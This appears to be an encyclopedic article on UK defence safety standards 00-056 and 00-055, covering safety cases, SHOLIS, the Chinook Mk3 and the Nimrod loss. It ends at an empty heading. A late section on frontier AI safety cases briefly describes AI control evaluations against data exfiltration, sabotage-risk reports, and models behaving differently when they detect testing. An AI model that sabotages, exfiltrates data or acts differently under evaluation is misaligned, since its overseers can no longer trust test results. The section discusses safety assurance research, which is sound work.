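# UK Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055: safety cases and software safety in procurement contracts

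## From prescribed software methods to argued safety cases, 1991 to 2007

Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056 set the UK Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) safety requirements for the companies that supply its equipment. Standard 00-056 covers managing safety across a whole system, such as an aircraft or a warship, while 00-055 covers the software and programmable hardware inside it. The MOD first issued both in April 1991, under the numbers 00-55 and 00-56. Because a defence standard (Def Stan) is not a law, it binds a contractor only when a contract requires it. A contractor that complies still has all its ordinary legal duties.

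The contracts are mainly those of Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD organisation that buys and supports equipment for the armed forces. The MOD formed DE&S in April 2007 by merging the Defence Procurement Agency with the Defence Logistics Organisation. Until 1999, the Procurement Executive bought the equipment. Two projects that are informative about the early standards, a shipboard advisory system for helicopters and the Chinook Mk3, began while it was in charge of buying.

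The basic terms appear in the 2007 issue of 00-56, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) standard *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to an accident, such as an altimeter that reads 300 feet too high. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once someone has demonstrated that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth, counting lost military capability as a cost. For the system to be safe, the remaining risk must also fall within limits that the contractor and the MOD agree for the project, and the system must meet any specific safety rules that apply to it. A safety case is the contractor's argument, supported by evidence, that the system meets these requirements.

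### Why software needed separate rules

When hydraulic pumps fail because their seals wear, an engineer with records of enough pumps can estimate how often this happens, and can fit a spare. Software does not wear out, so any fault in a program dates from when someone wrote or last changed it, and the same inputs in the same internal state trigger it every time. A back-up computer running the same program on the same data will therefore fail along with the main one. Engineers call such failures systematic. Geary pointed out in *Safety Management* (1991), which explains why the MOD wrote 00-56, that statistics of physical wear do not readily apply to them.

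Testing gives only limited assurance that software is safe. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and a rig running a million tests a second would need some 585,000 years to try them all. Testing every possible behaviour would amount to a proof, as Regehr remarks in *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, but no project has the time. Statistical sampling is also inadequate for confirming the very low failure rates that dangerous systems need. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, this is partly why software standards mostly regulate the development process rather than measured properties of the finished program.

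### What the MOD required in 1991 and 1997

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces the two standards to the MOD of the early 1980s. According to Geary, work on 00-56 began only in early 1989, to put 00-55 in context. The MOD released drafts of both later that year. The drafts were controversial because of formal methods, in which engineers write the specification in a mathematical notation so that they can prove that it is consistent and that the code satisfies it. In April 1989 a defence minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far such methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). Software suppliers objected that the technology of the day could not support so much formality. The requirement survived, and Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, described the result as a mandate for formal methods across a large and influential part of British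 industry.

Interim 00-55 applied only to software that a project had designated safety-critical. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* says that for this software the MOD wanted a formal specification, formal proof of both specification and code, fully independent verification and validation, and static analysis (examining a program without running it) to check information flow, timing and memory use. The MOD's guidance volume, *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), has separate articles on the design team, the verification and validation team, an independent safety auditor and the use of existing software. The Chinook purchase soon made the use of existing software a pressing issue.

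The second issue, of August 1997, extended 00-55 from safety-critical software to all safety-related software, and to the tools developers use to build and test it. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) already covers a software safety case, along with plans, reviews and audits. The software safety case therefore predates the later reform. In 1997 the standard included it alongside the prescribed methods, and its evidence contributed to the safety case for the whole system.

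The first purpose of 00-56 was to determine which software needed this treatment. The analyst listed the hazards of the complete system in its operational setting, then traced each one down through the design to the components whose failure could cause it. Each component received a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 according to its part in the possible accidents, with SIL4 for the most critical. A Hazard Log recorded the classification and what engineers had done about each hazard. Geary also wanted the process to let harmless systems out of the safety regime early, and said that correcting a flaw after production typically cost 100 times as much as correcting it during specification and design. Geary raised a further complication that rarely arises in civil standards. A ship's close-in gun system endangers people when it fires wrongly, but it endangers the whole crew when it fails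 to fire at an incoming missile.

The interim standard's title had limited 00-56 to computers and programmable electronics. The Ministry of Defence dropped that limit in the second issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (December 1996), but kept the four levels.

### SHOLIS: the 1991 rules carried out in full

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. Its database holds the permitted limits for each operation and type of helicopter. The program continually compares sensor readings with the selected limits and raises an alarm when conditions go outside them. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues said they believed SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 versions of both standards. Praxis Critical Systems, a British firm,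 wrote the software as a subcontractor.

The hazards included the loss of an aircraft, so any software that could contribute to one became SIL4. The team developed the rest to roughly SIL3. Both kinds ran on the same processor, and the engineers used information-flow analysis to show that the less critical code could not corrupt the data the alarms depended on.

The developers started from more than 4,000 statements of requirements in English and turned them into a 300-page specification, much of it in Z, a mathematical notation. They then wrote about 150 proofs, which filled 500 pages. Most showed that an operation had a defined result in every situation where a user could call for it. Others proved the safety properties, which were that the system would give a warning when readings went outside the limits and would not give false alarms, which could stop a helicopter from landing. The programmers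 then wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada with annotations that state what each routine should do. A tool used the code and annotations to generate some 9,000 logical conditions that had to hold, about 5,900 of which concerned run-time errors such as division by zero. Another tool proved 6,800 of the conditions automatically, and engineers dealt with the rest, nearly all with an interactive proof assistant.

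The whole project took 19 person-years. *The Value of Verification*, an earlier conference paper by King, Hammond and colleagues, gives the full breakdown by phase, using a slightly wider definition of a fault.

| Phase | Share of effort (%) | Share of faults found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 5 | 3.5 |
| Proof of the Z specification | 2.5 | 16 |
| High-level design | 2 | 1.5 |
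| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 17.5 | 26.5 |
| Unit testing | 25 | 16 |
| Integration testing | 1 | 1 |
| Proof of the code | 4 | 5.5 |
| System validation testing | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other, including management and safety engineering | 32 | 8 |

Proof of the specification found as many faults as unit testing with a tenth of the effort. Proof of the code also found more faults per hour than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first and had already removed the easier faults. Both the developers and the independent team had formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began, so the early proofs found faults that careful readers had missed. The provers found 50 faults in the specification, whereas the independent team found four while writing test cases from it with similar effort.

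Proof did not catch every fault, however. Testing found faults in two small but critical calculations because SPARK's proof model could not handle rounding precisely. System validation often exposed requirements that were wrong or that the team had translated wrongly into Z, and code can match a mistaken specification perfectly. The proofs largely excluded the compiler and the device drivers. King and colleagues acknowledged that their data covered only 330 faults on one commercial project, did not rank them by severity, and came from a simple single-processor design that made proof easier. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which also owned the SPARK tools. SHOLIS refutes the suppliers' complaint that nobody could meet the 1991 rules, but it provides much less evidence on whether every project should have had to meet them.

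Chapman describes a less successful project, a SIL4 control system whose developers generated the code first and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The conversion forced late changes to the design, progress slowed, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements. This kind of evidence is hard to add to software after it has been written, as the MOD soon found with eight helicopters.

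### The Chinook Mk3

In July 1995 the MOD decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. They were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998. According to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, the new displays would not fit into the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the budget did not cover one, so the project settled on a mixture of old analogue instruments and new digital displays that no other aircraft had.

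By December 2001 the contractor had delivered all eight, and they met the contract, but the Royal Air Force could not use them. The cockpit relied on software, and the contract did not require anyone to analyse the code and its documentation to UK defence standards. Officials had thought this unnecessary because the displays derived from the Dutch ones, and they expected to base a safety case on the similarity. The hybrid cockpit turned out to be too different, and nobody could show whether its software was sound. One of the main avionics contractors later offered access to some of the data. The auditors warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the available techniques.

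In the meantime crews could fly the aircraft only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and by looking outside rather than at the flight displays, which allowed only limited trials. The gaps in the contract went well beyond software. The contract specified 32 of 100 features that the MOD had called essential, and another 23 came with the basic Chinook design.

In 2004 the auditors estimated that making the aircraft as capable as the existing fleet would cost a further £127 million and take until mid-2007. The repair project, Fix to Field, moved slowly. In March 2007, with troops in Afghanistan short of helicopters, the MOD cancelled it and decided to convert the aircraft to the older Mk2 standard instead. By June 2008 they had still not flown operationally, and the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* put the total cost at about £422 million, or about £53 million per aircraft. FlightGlobal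 reported that deliveries would run from mid-2009 through 2010. UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook Helicopter Programme* (2009) concluded that an ill-defined contract had prevented easy access to the source code on which certification depended, and that troops had as a result made more journeys by road, which were dangerous.

When the MOD decided on this purchase, both standards already existed in interim form and called for proofs, static analysis and independent assessment. They had no effect because the contract did not include those requirements, and a supplier has to deliver only what its contract lists. The omission was avoidable. Chapman reports that for another foreign aircraft of the period, the Lockheed C-130J transport, the Royal Air Force, as lead military customer, required static analysis of software in addition to civil certification, and received it.

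### Goals in place of methods

The MOD changed its approach on 17 December 2004, with interim Issue 3 of 00-56. Issue 4 followed on 1 June 2007, with clearer wording and no interim label. Both issues require the contractor to meet certain goals and justify its own way of meeting them. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) presented the gain as flexibility, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components.

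A firm that sells a commercial operating system, or avionics designed for another air force, finished the development years ago. It has no formal specification and could hardly write an honest one afterwards. If the rules prescribe methods, the MOD must therefore reject the product, pay to have it redeveloped or waive the rules. Rules that set goals let the contractor argue from existing evidence, such as certification to a civil standard like DO-178B, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, perhaps with new tests and a record of service. Somebody must then judge whether the argument is sound, and Hamilton expected both suppliers and buyers to need new skills. The Chinook is a warning here as well, because the MOD had accepted its cockpit's resemblance to the Dutch one as an argument for safety before anyone checked it.

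Issue 4 makes omissions easier to spot. A company bidding for a contract that requires the standard must state how it will comply, and must keep a table showing which clauses it will meet, which it will not, and why. The MOD and the contractor may agree to drop or replace a requirement only if the change harms neither the system's safety nor the evidence for it. These rules apply only once the MOD has put the standard in the invitation to tender.

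### The definition of a safety case

The standard now relied on the safety case, which Issue 4 defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to include the reasons why the evidence is enough. Test reports alone do not qualify, however many there are, without an account of which claim each report supports and how those claims together show that the system is safe.

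Evidence should be objective where possible. The amount needed depends on the danger the system could pose, its complexity and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. The evidence must also be diverse, so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. On SHOLIS, for example, proof and testing each found faults that the other had missed.

The safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but the standard's list of definitions includes none of these words. To be compelling, the evidence has to convince the Duty Holder, the MOD official with specific responsibilities for managing the system's safety. This is the most troublesome of the three requirements, because a bad case may also persuade. The MOD accepted a case full of errors for its Nimrod aircraft before the accident of 2006. The case must be comprehensible because many of the people who decide are not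 software specialists. The contractor produces a safety case report for them, which summarises the case at one point in time. "Valid" means at least that the conclusion follows from the evidence, and the clauses on feedback suggest that this must remain true while the system is in use. The contractor has to collect data from use, investigate anything that might refute the argument, and correct the system and revise the case if the data do refute it.

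The remaining words limit the claim to a system that is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Contractor and Duty Holder must agree on the system's boundaries and operating environment, which includes all the external conditions, natural or induced, that the system is exposed to. A change of use can therefore invalidate a sound safety case even if the software is unchanged. In the Chinook's case, the equipment around the displays had changed, so any safety claim would have had to cover the changed system.

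### The gap left by 00-55

On 29 April 2005 the MOD declared 00-55 obsolete. People expected 00-56 to supply software guidance instead, but according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014), it never did so satisfactorily, despite several attempts. The mandatory part of Issue 4 of 00-56 mentions software only as one of the things a system may contain. It has no integrity levels and does not require formal proof. Guidance on complex electronics went into a second, optional part.

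Contractors therefore knew that their evidence had to be compelling, but had little guidance on how much analysis would be enough. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues reported that this was a problem for many projects, including the Chinook Mk3, whose team had trouble determining the safety of both the engine control software and the cockpit displays. Under the guidance they completed for the MOD in August 2009, a software safety argument should show that the safety requirements are right, that the software meets them, and that engineers can trace each one up to a hazard and down to the code. The software and its development must also be good enough for the evidence to be trusted, which rules out basic errors such as division by zero. The contractor has to identify any missing information and either supply it or show that the cost of doing so would be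 out of proportion to the benefit, a test close to the one ALARP applies to risk.

Suppliers went on using the old text of 00-55 after its withdrawal. Jolliffe notes that it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The MOD brought it back in a new form in December 2014.

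## The Nimrod review, later criticism and the spread of safety cases, 2006 to 2026

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Helmand, Afghanistan, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The MOD and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet eighteen months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

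### Four years of work on the Nimrod safety case

Work on the Nimrod's safety case began in April 2001, before MOD regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The work ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The aircraft dated from the 1960s, so engineers wrote its safety case more than 30 years after the original design.

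The Review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes each organisation's role in the safety case. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD office that managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

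BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by a duct carrying very hot air, was open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

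The MOD's project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and, by the Review's account, wrongly rated H73 "Tolerable". Outsourcing therefore explains only part of the failure, although Haddon-Cave said in the speech that the case had been entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. The Review also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to check the paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought the hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have alerted them to the danger.

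### The fire argument, claim by claim

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the MOD's air safety regulator, compares statements in the Nimrod safety case with the facts. The fire began in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank. The safety case's statements about this bay can be arranged as an argument. Its top-level claim is that the risk of a catastrophic fire there is tolerable and ALARP, and three sub-claims support it.

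| Sub-claim | Evidence in the safety case | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel will hardly ever get into the bay | A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006; fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling could run back along the fuselage and in through the joints |
| Nothing there will ignite the fuel | The duct is in use only while the engines start, and insulation keeps its surface cooler | Crews routinely used the duct throughout the flight for air conditioning; the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition |
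| If a fire starts, equipment will detect it and put it out | The bay has fire detection and suppression | The bay had neither |

A fire needs both fuel and a source of ignition, so there can be no fire if either of the first two sub-claims is true. The third provides a further defence. Suppose an analyst in 2004 had found only the records of leaks. Those would have refuted the first sub-claim, but the top-level claim could still have rested on the second. If the analyst had then asked a crew member when the duct was hot, the answer would have refuted the second too. The top-level claim would then have depended on fire-fighting equipment, and a look inside the bay would have shown that there was none.

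All three lines of defence in the argument were wrong, so none could make up for a mistake in another. The errors had a common cause. The people writing the safety case worked largely from documents, and nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, took part. Few people there knew the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton.

According to the manual, XV230 may well have had no broken parts. The fuel most likely came from a valve that released it during refuelling, as designed, and the duct was also working normally. An analysis based only on how often each part fails would have missed this accident, even with accurate failure rates.

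### Haddon-Cave's risk cases

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft consisted mostly of searches through decades-old design documents and ignored the effects of age. Auditors checked whether a project had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

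Haddon-Cave still wanted the MOD to keep the method. The Review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one case for its whole life, backed by one risk register. The services or their regulator would write it in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The cases were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Haddon-Cave also endorsed a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that because no system is absolutely safe, the case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where they are not.

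By 2013, the Government had accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case", which it defines as 00-56 does. Once an aircraft is in service, a senior officer responsible for operating it now owns its safety case. That case covers crews, training and procedures as well as equipment, so a contractor's safety case under 00-056 can supply only part of it.

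The old practices continued after the reform. The Authority's manual, which dates from several years after the Review, describes safety cases that were often led by DE&S teams and concentrated on equipment. According to the manual, they were all too often stores of evidence that was not connected to any claim.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributes the problem to the task itself. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away other evidence, a tendency known as confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) therefore used the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins read the paper as suggesting that such cases may do harm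 even apart from their cost.

The bias could also affect the reviewer. In the mailing-list exchange *NYTimes* (2014), one participant summarised Leveson's view that a regulator who reads a safety case comes to share the outlook of the people who wrote it, when the regulator's job is to oppose that outlook. Leveson instead proposes using hazard analysis during design to produce the requirements that make a system safe. *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a talk that year in which Leveson told engineers that using hazard analysis to prove a system safe was futile.

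The Nimrod example supports this account, since everyone involved believed the conclusion before the work began. But 30 years of flying had already persuaded them, so the example does not show whether the format caused the bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes the problem as general and cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

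Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, drawing on long experience of offshore oil and gas that included helping to develop the British safety case regime and designing Australia's regulator. Wilkinson accepted that the bias was real but said that rigorous challenge by a competent regulator was there to counter it. Prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since a company can follow all of them without showing that its platform is safe. Wilkinson also pointed out that Leveson's paper gave no source for its claim that offshore production and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

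Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in the 2014 exchange why assessors in civil aerospace did not suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list post, says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that its author had seen no systematic bias among safety case assessors. This testimony comes from people who know the work well, but confirmation bias is hard to notice in oneself or one's colleagues. Ladkin's comparison is the better point, because a bias that affected every kind of certification would be a reason to improve the checking rather than a particular reason to abandon safety cases.

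### How little anyone has measured

Neither side has good data. Wilkinson agreed with Leveson that there were few rigorous studies, and explained why they are difficult. Major accidents are rare, many other things influence them, and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. Records of minor injuries do not help, because they correlate poorly with the risk of an explosion.

Wilkinson relied instead on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British offshore regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before preparing a safety case. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some firms questioned the cost. However, Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, which people can sincerely report even if the number of accidents does not fall.

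Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, say it is unknown whether most safety activities of any kind work and justify their cost. They reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites Graydon and Holloway, among others, for another weakness, that safety cases do not capture confidence and uncertainty well. Some researchers have tried to fix this by calculating how much confidence to place in an argument, but the proposed calculations sometimes give implausible results.

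### Do the standard's remedies work?

Three provisions of Standard 00-56 are relevant to Leveson's objection. Contractors must look for counter-evidence as well as supporting evidence, their evidence must be diverse, and independent auditors examine the work.

The search for counter-evidence is the most direct of these, because it changes the question the engineer has to answer. On the Nimrod it would have meant asking for every report of fuel where it should not be. But the contractor conducts the search and has reason to stop early, because it wants to be paid. Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave recommended to the nuclear engineers, describes the "apologetic safety case", in which the authors discover a flaw too late to redesign the system and look for reasons to accept it.

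Diverse evidence had worked well on SHOLIS. The Nimrod's three sub-claims covered different subjects, but their authors had not properly checked any of them against the aircraft in use. Diverse evidence must come from different sources as well as cover different subjects.

QinetiQ, the Nimrod's nominally independent adviser, signed off work it had not read. Kelly warned that organisations train people to write safety cases but neglect the skills needed to criticise them. The remedies can therefore meet Leveson's objection only when the reviewer knows how the equipment is used in practice, has time to examine the argument, and can reject it. Even if the standard requires an audit, it cannot ensure that the customer is willing to delay an aircraft.

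### Goal Structuring Notation and the spread of the definition

Much of the wider influence of British defence practice came through Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. Lines run down from the main claim at the top, through the reasoning, to narrower claims and then the evidence. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the 1990s with public research funding, according to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. They had first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument directly, but engineers needed to see the reasoning at several levels of detail. Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace were among the firms that tried it early.

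Kelly (2003) introduced GSN to automotive and aerospace engineers and discussed the definition of a software safety case in 00-55. GSN later spread well beyond defence. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, and 2010 guidance on infusion pumps from the US Food and Drug Administration both cite Kelly's thesis. Air traffic managers and railway engineers also use GSN. Adelard, which sells software for drawing the diagrams, reported that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN.

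Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can improve a safety argument, but it can also make a poor one look better. York quotes the Review's description of GSN as a useful way to present a complex argument. Haddon-Cave also complained of consultants' outsized charts, and later recalled some that were yards long. He warned that authors may work backwards from the top box, which already contains the claim that the system is safe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added provisions for dialectic arguments, which allow a reviewer to draw a challenge next to the claim it attacks. A reviewer who had found the Nimrod leak records could have used this notation to place them beside the million-hour figure.

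The Military Aviation Authority openly takes its definition of a safety case from 00-56. The GSN standard, to which the MOD contributed, defines an assurance case as an argument that something "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". This follows the pattern of 00-56 but widens the subject from safety to any intended behaviour. BSI's *Safety case* (2023), the British standards body's definition for automated vehicles, is also close, but the argument need only be "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe. Under that wording a bad argument still counts as a safety case, whereas 00-56 requires a valid one. The GSN and BSI definitions are probably related to the defence definition, but a common source in British safety engineering would also explain the resemblance.

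The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced a licensing regime that required safety cases, 26 years before the MOD issued 00-56. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people led to the 1992 regulations that required them offshore. A later Cullen inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that railway companies' safety cases had become bureaucratic and relied too much on consultants, years before Haddon-Cave said the same of the MOD's. In these industries an operator generally has to satisfy a regulator before it may operate, while under 00-56 a supplier has to satisfy a customer.

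The Nimrod's failure has probably been cited more widely than the definition. ONR's *Safety cases*, the British nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on the failure. In the United States, the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the failure as an example of a "paperwork culture", where staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

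### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defined a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. This closely resembles the definition in 00-56, except that 00-56 also refers to a given application.

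Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then worked out examples with outside colleagues. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and must not smuggle out sensitive data. A team of testers builds models that deliberately try to do so in an imitation of the company's systems. The argument rests on three conditions: the testers have brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test to real use. A single theft that the controls missed in real use would be evidence against the second condition.

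The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for safety case reviews before the release of models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, and for some large internal deployments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report. In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had argued that companies were unlikely to produce safety cases giving high assurance if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, and unlikely to slow down for lack of them.

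SHOLIS, the shipboard helicopter system, had one purpose, so its developers could list the sensors, the operations and the ways a wrong answer might kill someone. Developers of a general-purpose model have no such list, because users decide what to do with the model after release. Korbak and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their argument to one agent, one company and one kind of harm, so it would not cover the same model sold to the public.

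The environment is also harder to specify for an AI model than for a ship's software, because some users will deliberately look for ways past the model's safeguards. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which would make test results a weaker guide to its behaviour in real use. The Nimrod's safety case described an aircraft that differed from the one in service, and the same error is easier to make when nobody can inspect why a system behaves as it does.

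The customer's role is the hardest thing to reproduce. The MOD can withhold acceptance of an aircraft, and a nuclear regulator can withhold a licence. An AI company that voluntarily publishes a safety case writes the argument, judges it and profits from the release. Anthropic's pilot report covered models already on sale, so METR could criticise the reasoning but had no opportunity to stop the launch. Wilkinson's answer to Leveson depended on a regulator with the standing to challenge the case, and a voluntary review after release does not provide one.

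## How the standards bind contractors, 2014 to 2026

The MOD reissued 00-055 in December 2014 to fill the gap in its guidance on software. The new version covers "programmable elements", the MOD's term for software and programmable hardware. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a staff bulletin, introduced it as Interim Issue 3. Issue 4 followed in 2016. The current text is Issue 5, the MOD's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (28 July 2021). Issue 8 of 00-056 Part 1, which contains the requirements, appeared on 14 October 2023 with a new issue of Part 2, the guidance. Standards catalogues still listed both standards as current in 2026.

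The main change in Issue 8 was to replace "should" with "shall", which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did to avoid commercial ambiguity. A contractor can decline a recommendation, marked by "should", but has to meet a requirement, marked by "shall", unless the MOD agrees otherwise. The editors missed a few places, including a clause under which any safety requirement not shown to be met "should be highlighted", although other clauses oblige the contractor to record such shortfalls.

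A reorganisation called Defence Reform has since placed procurement under a National Armaments Director and divided the MOD into four top-level areas. The MOD revised its department-wide safety policy, *JSP815 Defence Safety Management System Guidance Framework* (2026), in September 2026 to reflect these changes. A contractor owes its duties under the standards to the MOD as a whole, so they do not depend on DE&S's position within the ministry.

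### Before the tender: ASEMS

DE&S runs its projects under its own rules, the Acquisition Safety and Environmental Management System (ASEMS), which apply to MOD staff, whereas 00-056 applies to the contractor. Its safety procedures cover each step from the first hazard analysis to the acceptance of risk. Each project's delivery team must maintain a safety case for the life of the equipment. For large systems, the team must also score the coverage of the safety case report with a standard tool and send the results to DE&S's central safety staff.

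The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022) states that a delivery team influences safety most by setting the right requirements and hiring competent contractors. The team carries out a preliminary hazard analysis before inviting bids and derives safety targets from it, such as a maximum probability of death per operating hour. The procedure warns that it is generally impossible to demonstrate that a system has met such a figure, even over its whole life. The figure mainly indicates how much rigour the MOD expects.

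To judge competence, the team sends bidders a questionnaire about who would be responsible for safety, what methods they would use, and whether any authority has taken enforcement action against the company. The team may also ask for the CVs of senior safety staff. If the answers show that a company is not competent, the team should reject the bid.

According to the same procedure, the MOD's move from prescribed methods to goals has disadvantages. Prescriptive rules are easier to write into a contract and less easily corrupted by pressure on schedules and resources, but they suit new technology badly and discourage a company from looking for further improvements once it has complied. Goals leave more to be negotiated by people who have a budget and a delivery date to meet.

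### From invitation to contract

The negotiation begins with tailoring, which only the MOD can authorise. Before issuing the invitation to tender, the MOD can waive a clause of 00-056, accept partial compliance, add a requirement, or let the contractor meet a clause in another way. For example, a company that will only maintain a vehicle may not have to meet the clauses on designing one.

Each bidder submits a compliance matrix, a table in which it marks each clause as full compliance, full compliance by an alternative method, partial compliance or a waiver. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) supplies a template, which also shows how much change it will accept. The contractor's duties to keep its safety data, deliver a safety case report and give an independent auditor access are mandatory. The hazard log report is tailorable. So are the contractor's own safety audits, because the MOD may hire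 someone else to do them. Even a mandatory clause can change if there is a robust reason. How strongly the new "shall" requirements bind a contractor therefore depends on how many of them remain in the agreed matrix.

A draft safety management plan comes with the matrix. It must cover subcontractors' work and set out who will do which safety tasks, when, and with what methods and tools. Where safety is likely to decide the competition, the MOD may also ask for a draft safety case report that outlines the argument. This lets it find a weak argument before committing any money to the design.

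At contract award the agreed matrix becomes part of the contract, and any later departure from it needs both sides' consent and perhaps a contract amendment. The two sides must also agree the safety management plan before any safety work begins. The main contractor then has to pass the relevant requirements on to its subcontractors, have them audited, and keep the evidence that they complied. A supplier two or three tiers down may hold the only records of how a component was developed. If nobody has asked for those records, the main contractor may be unable to show that the component is safe, as the MOD was with the Chinook Mk3's software.

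### The winch and the lifeboat

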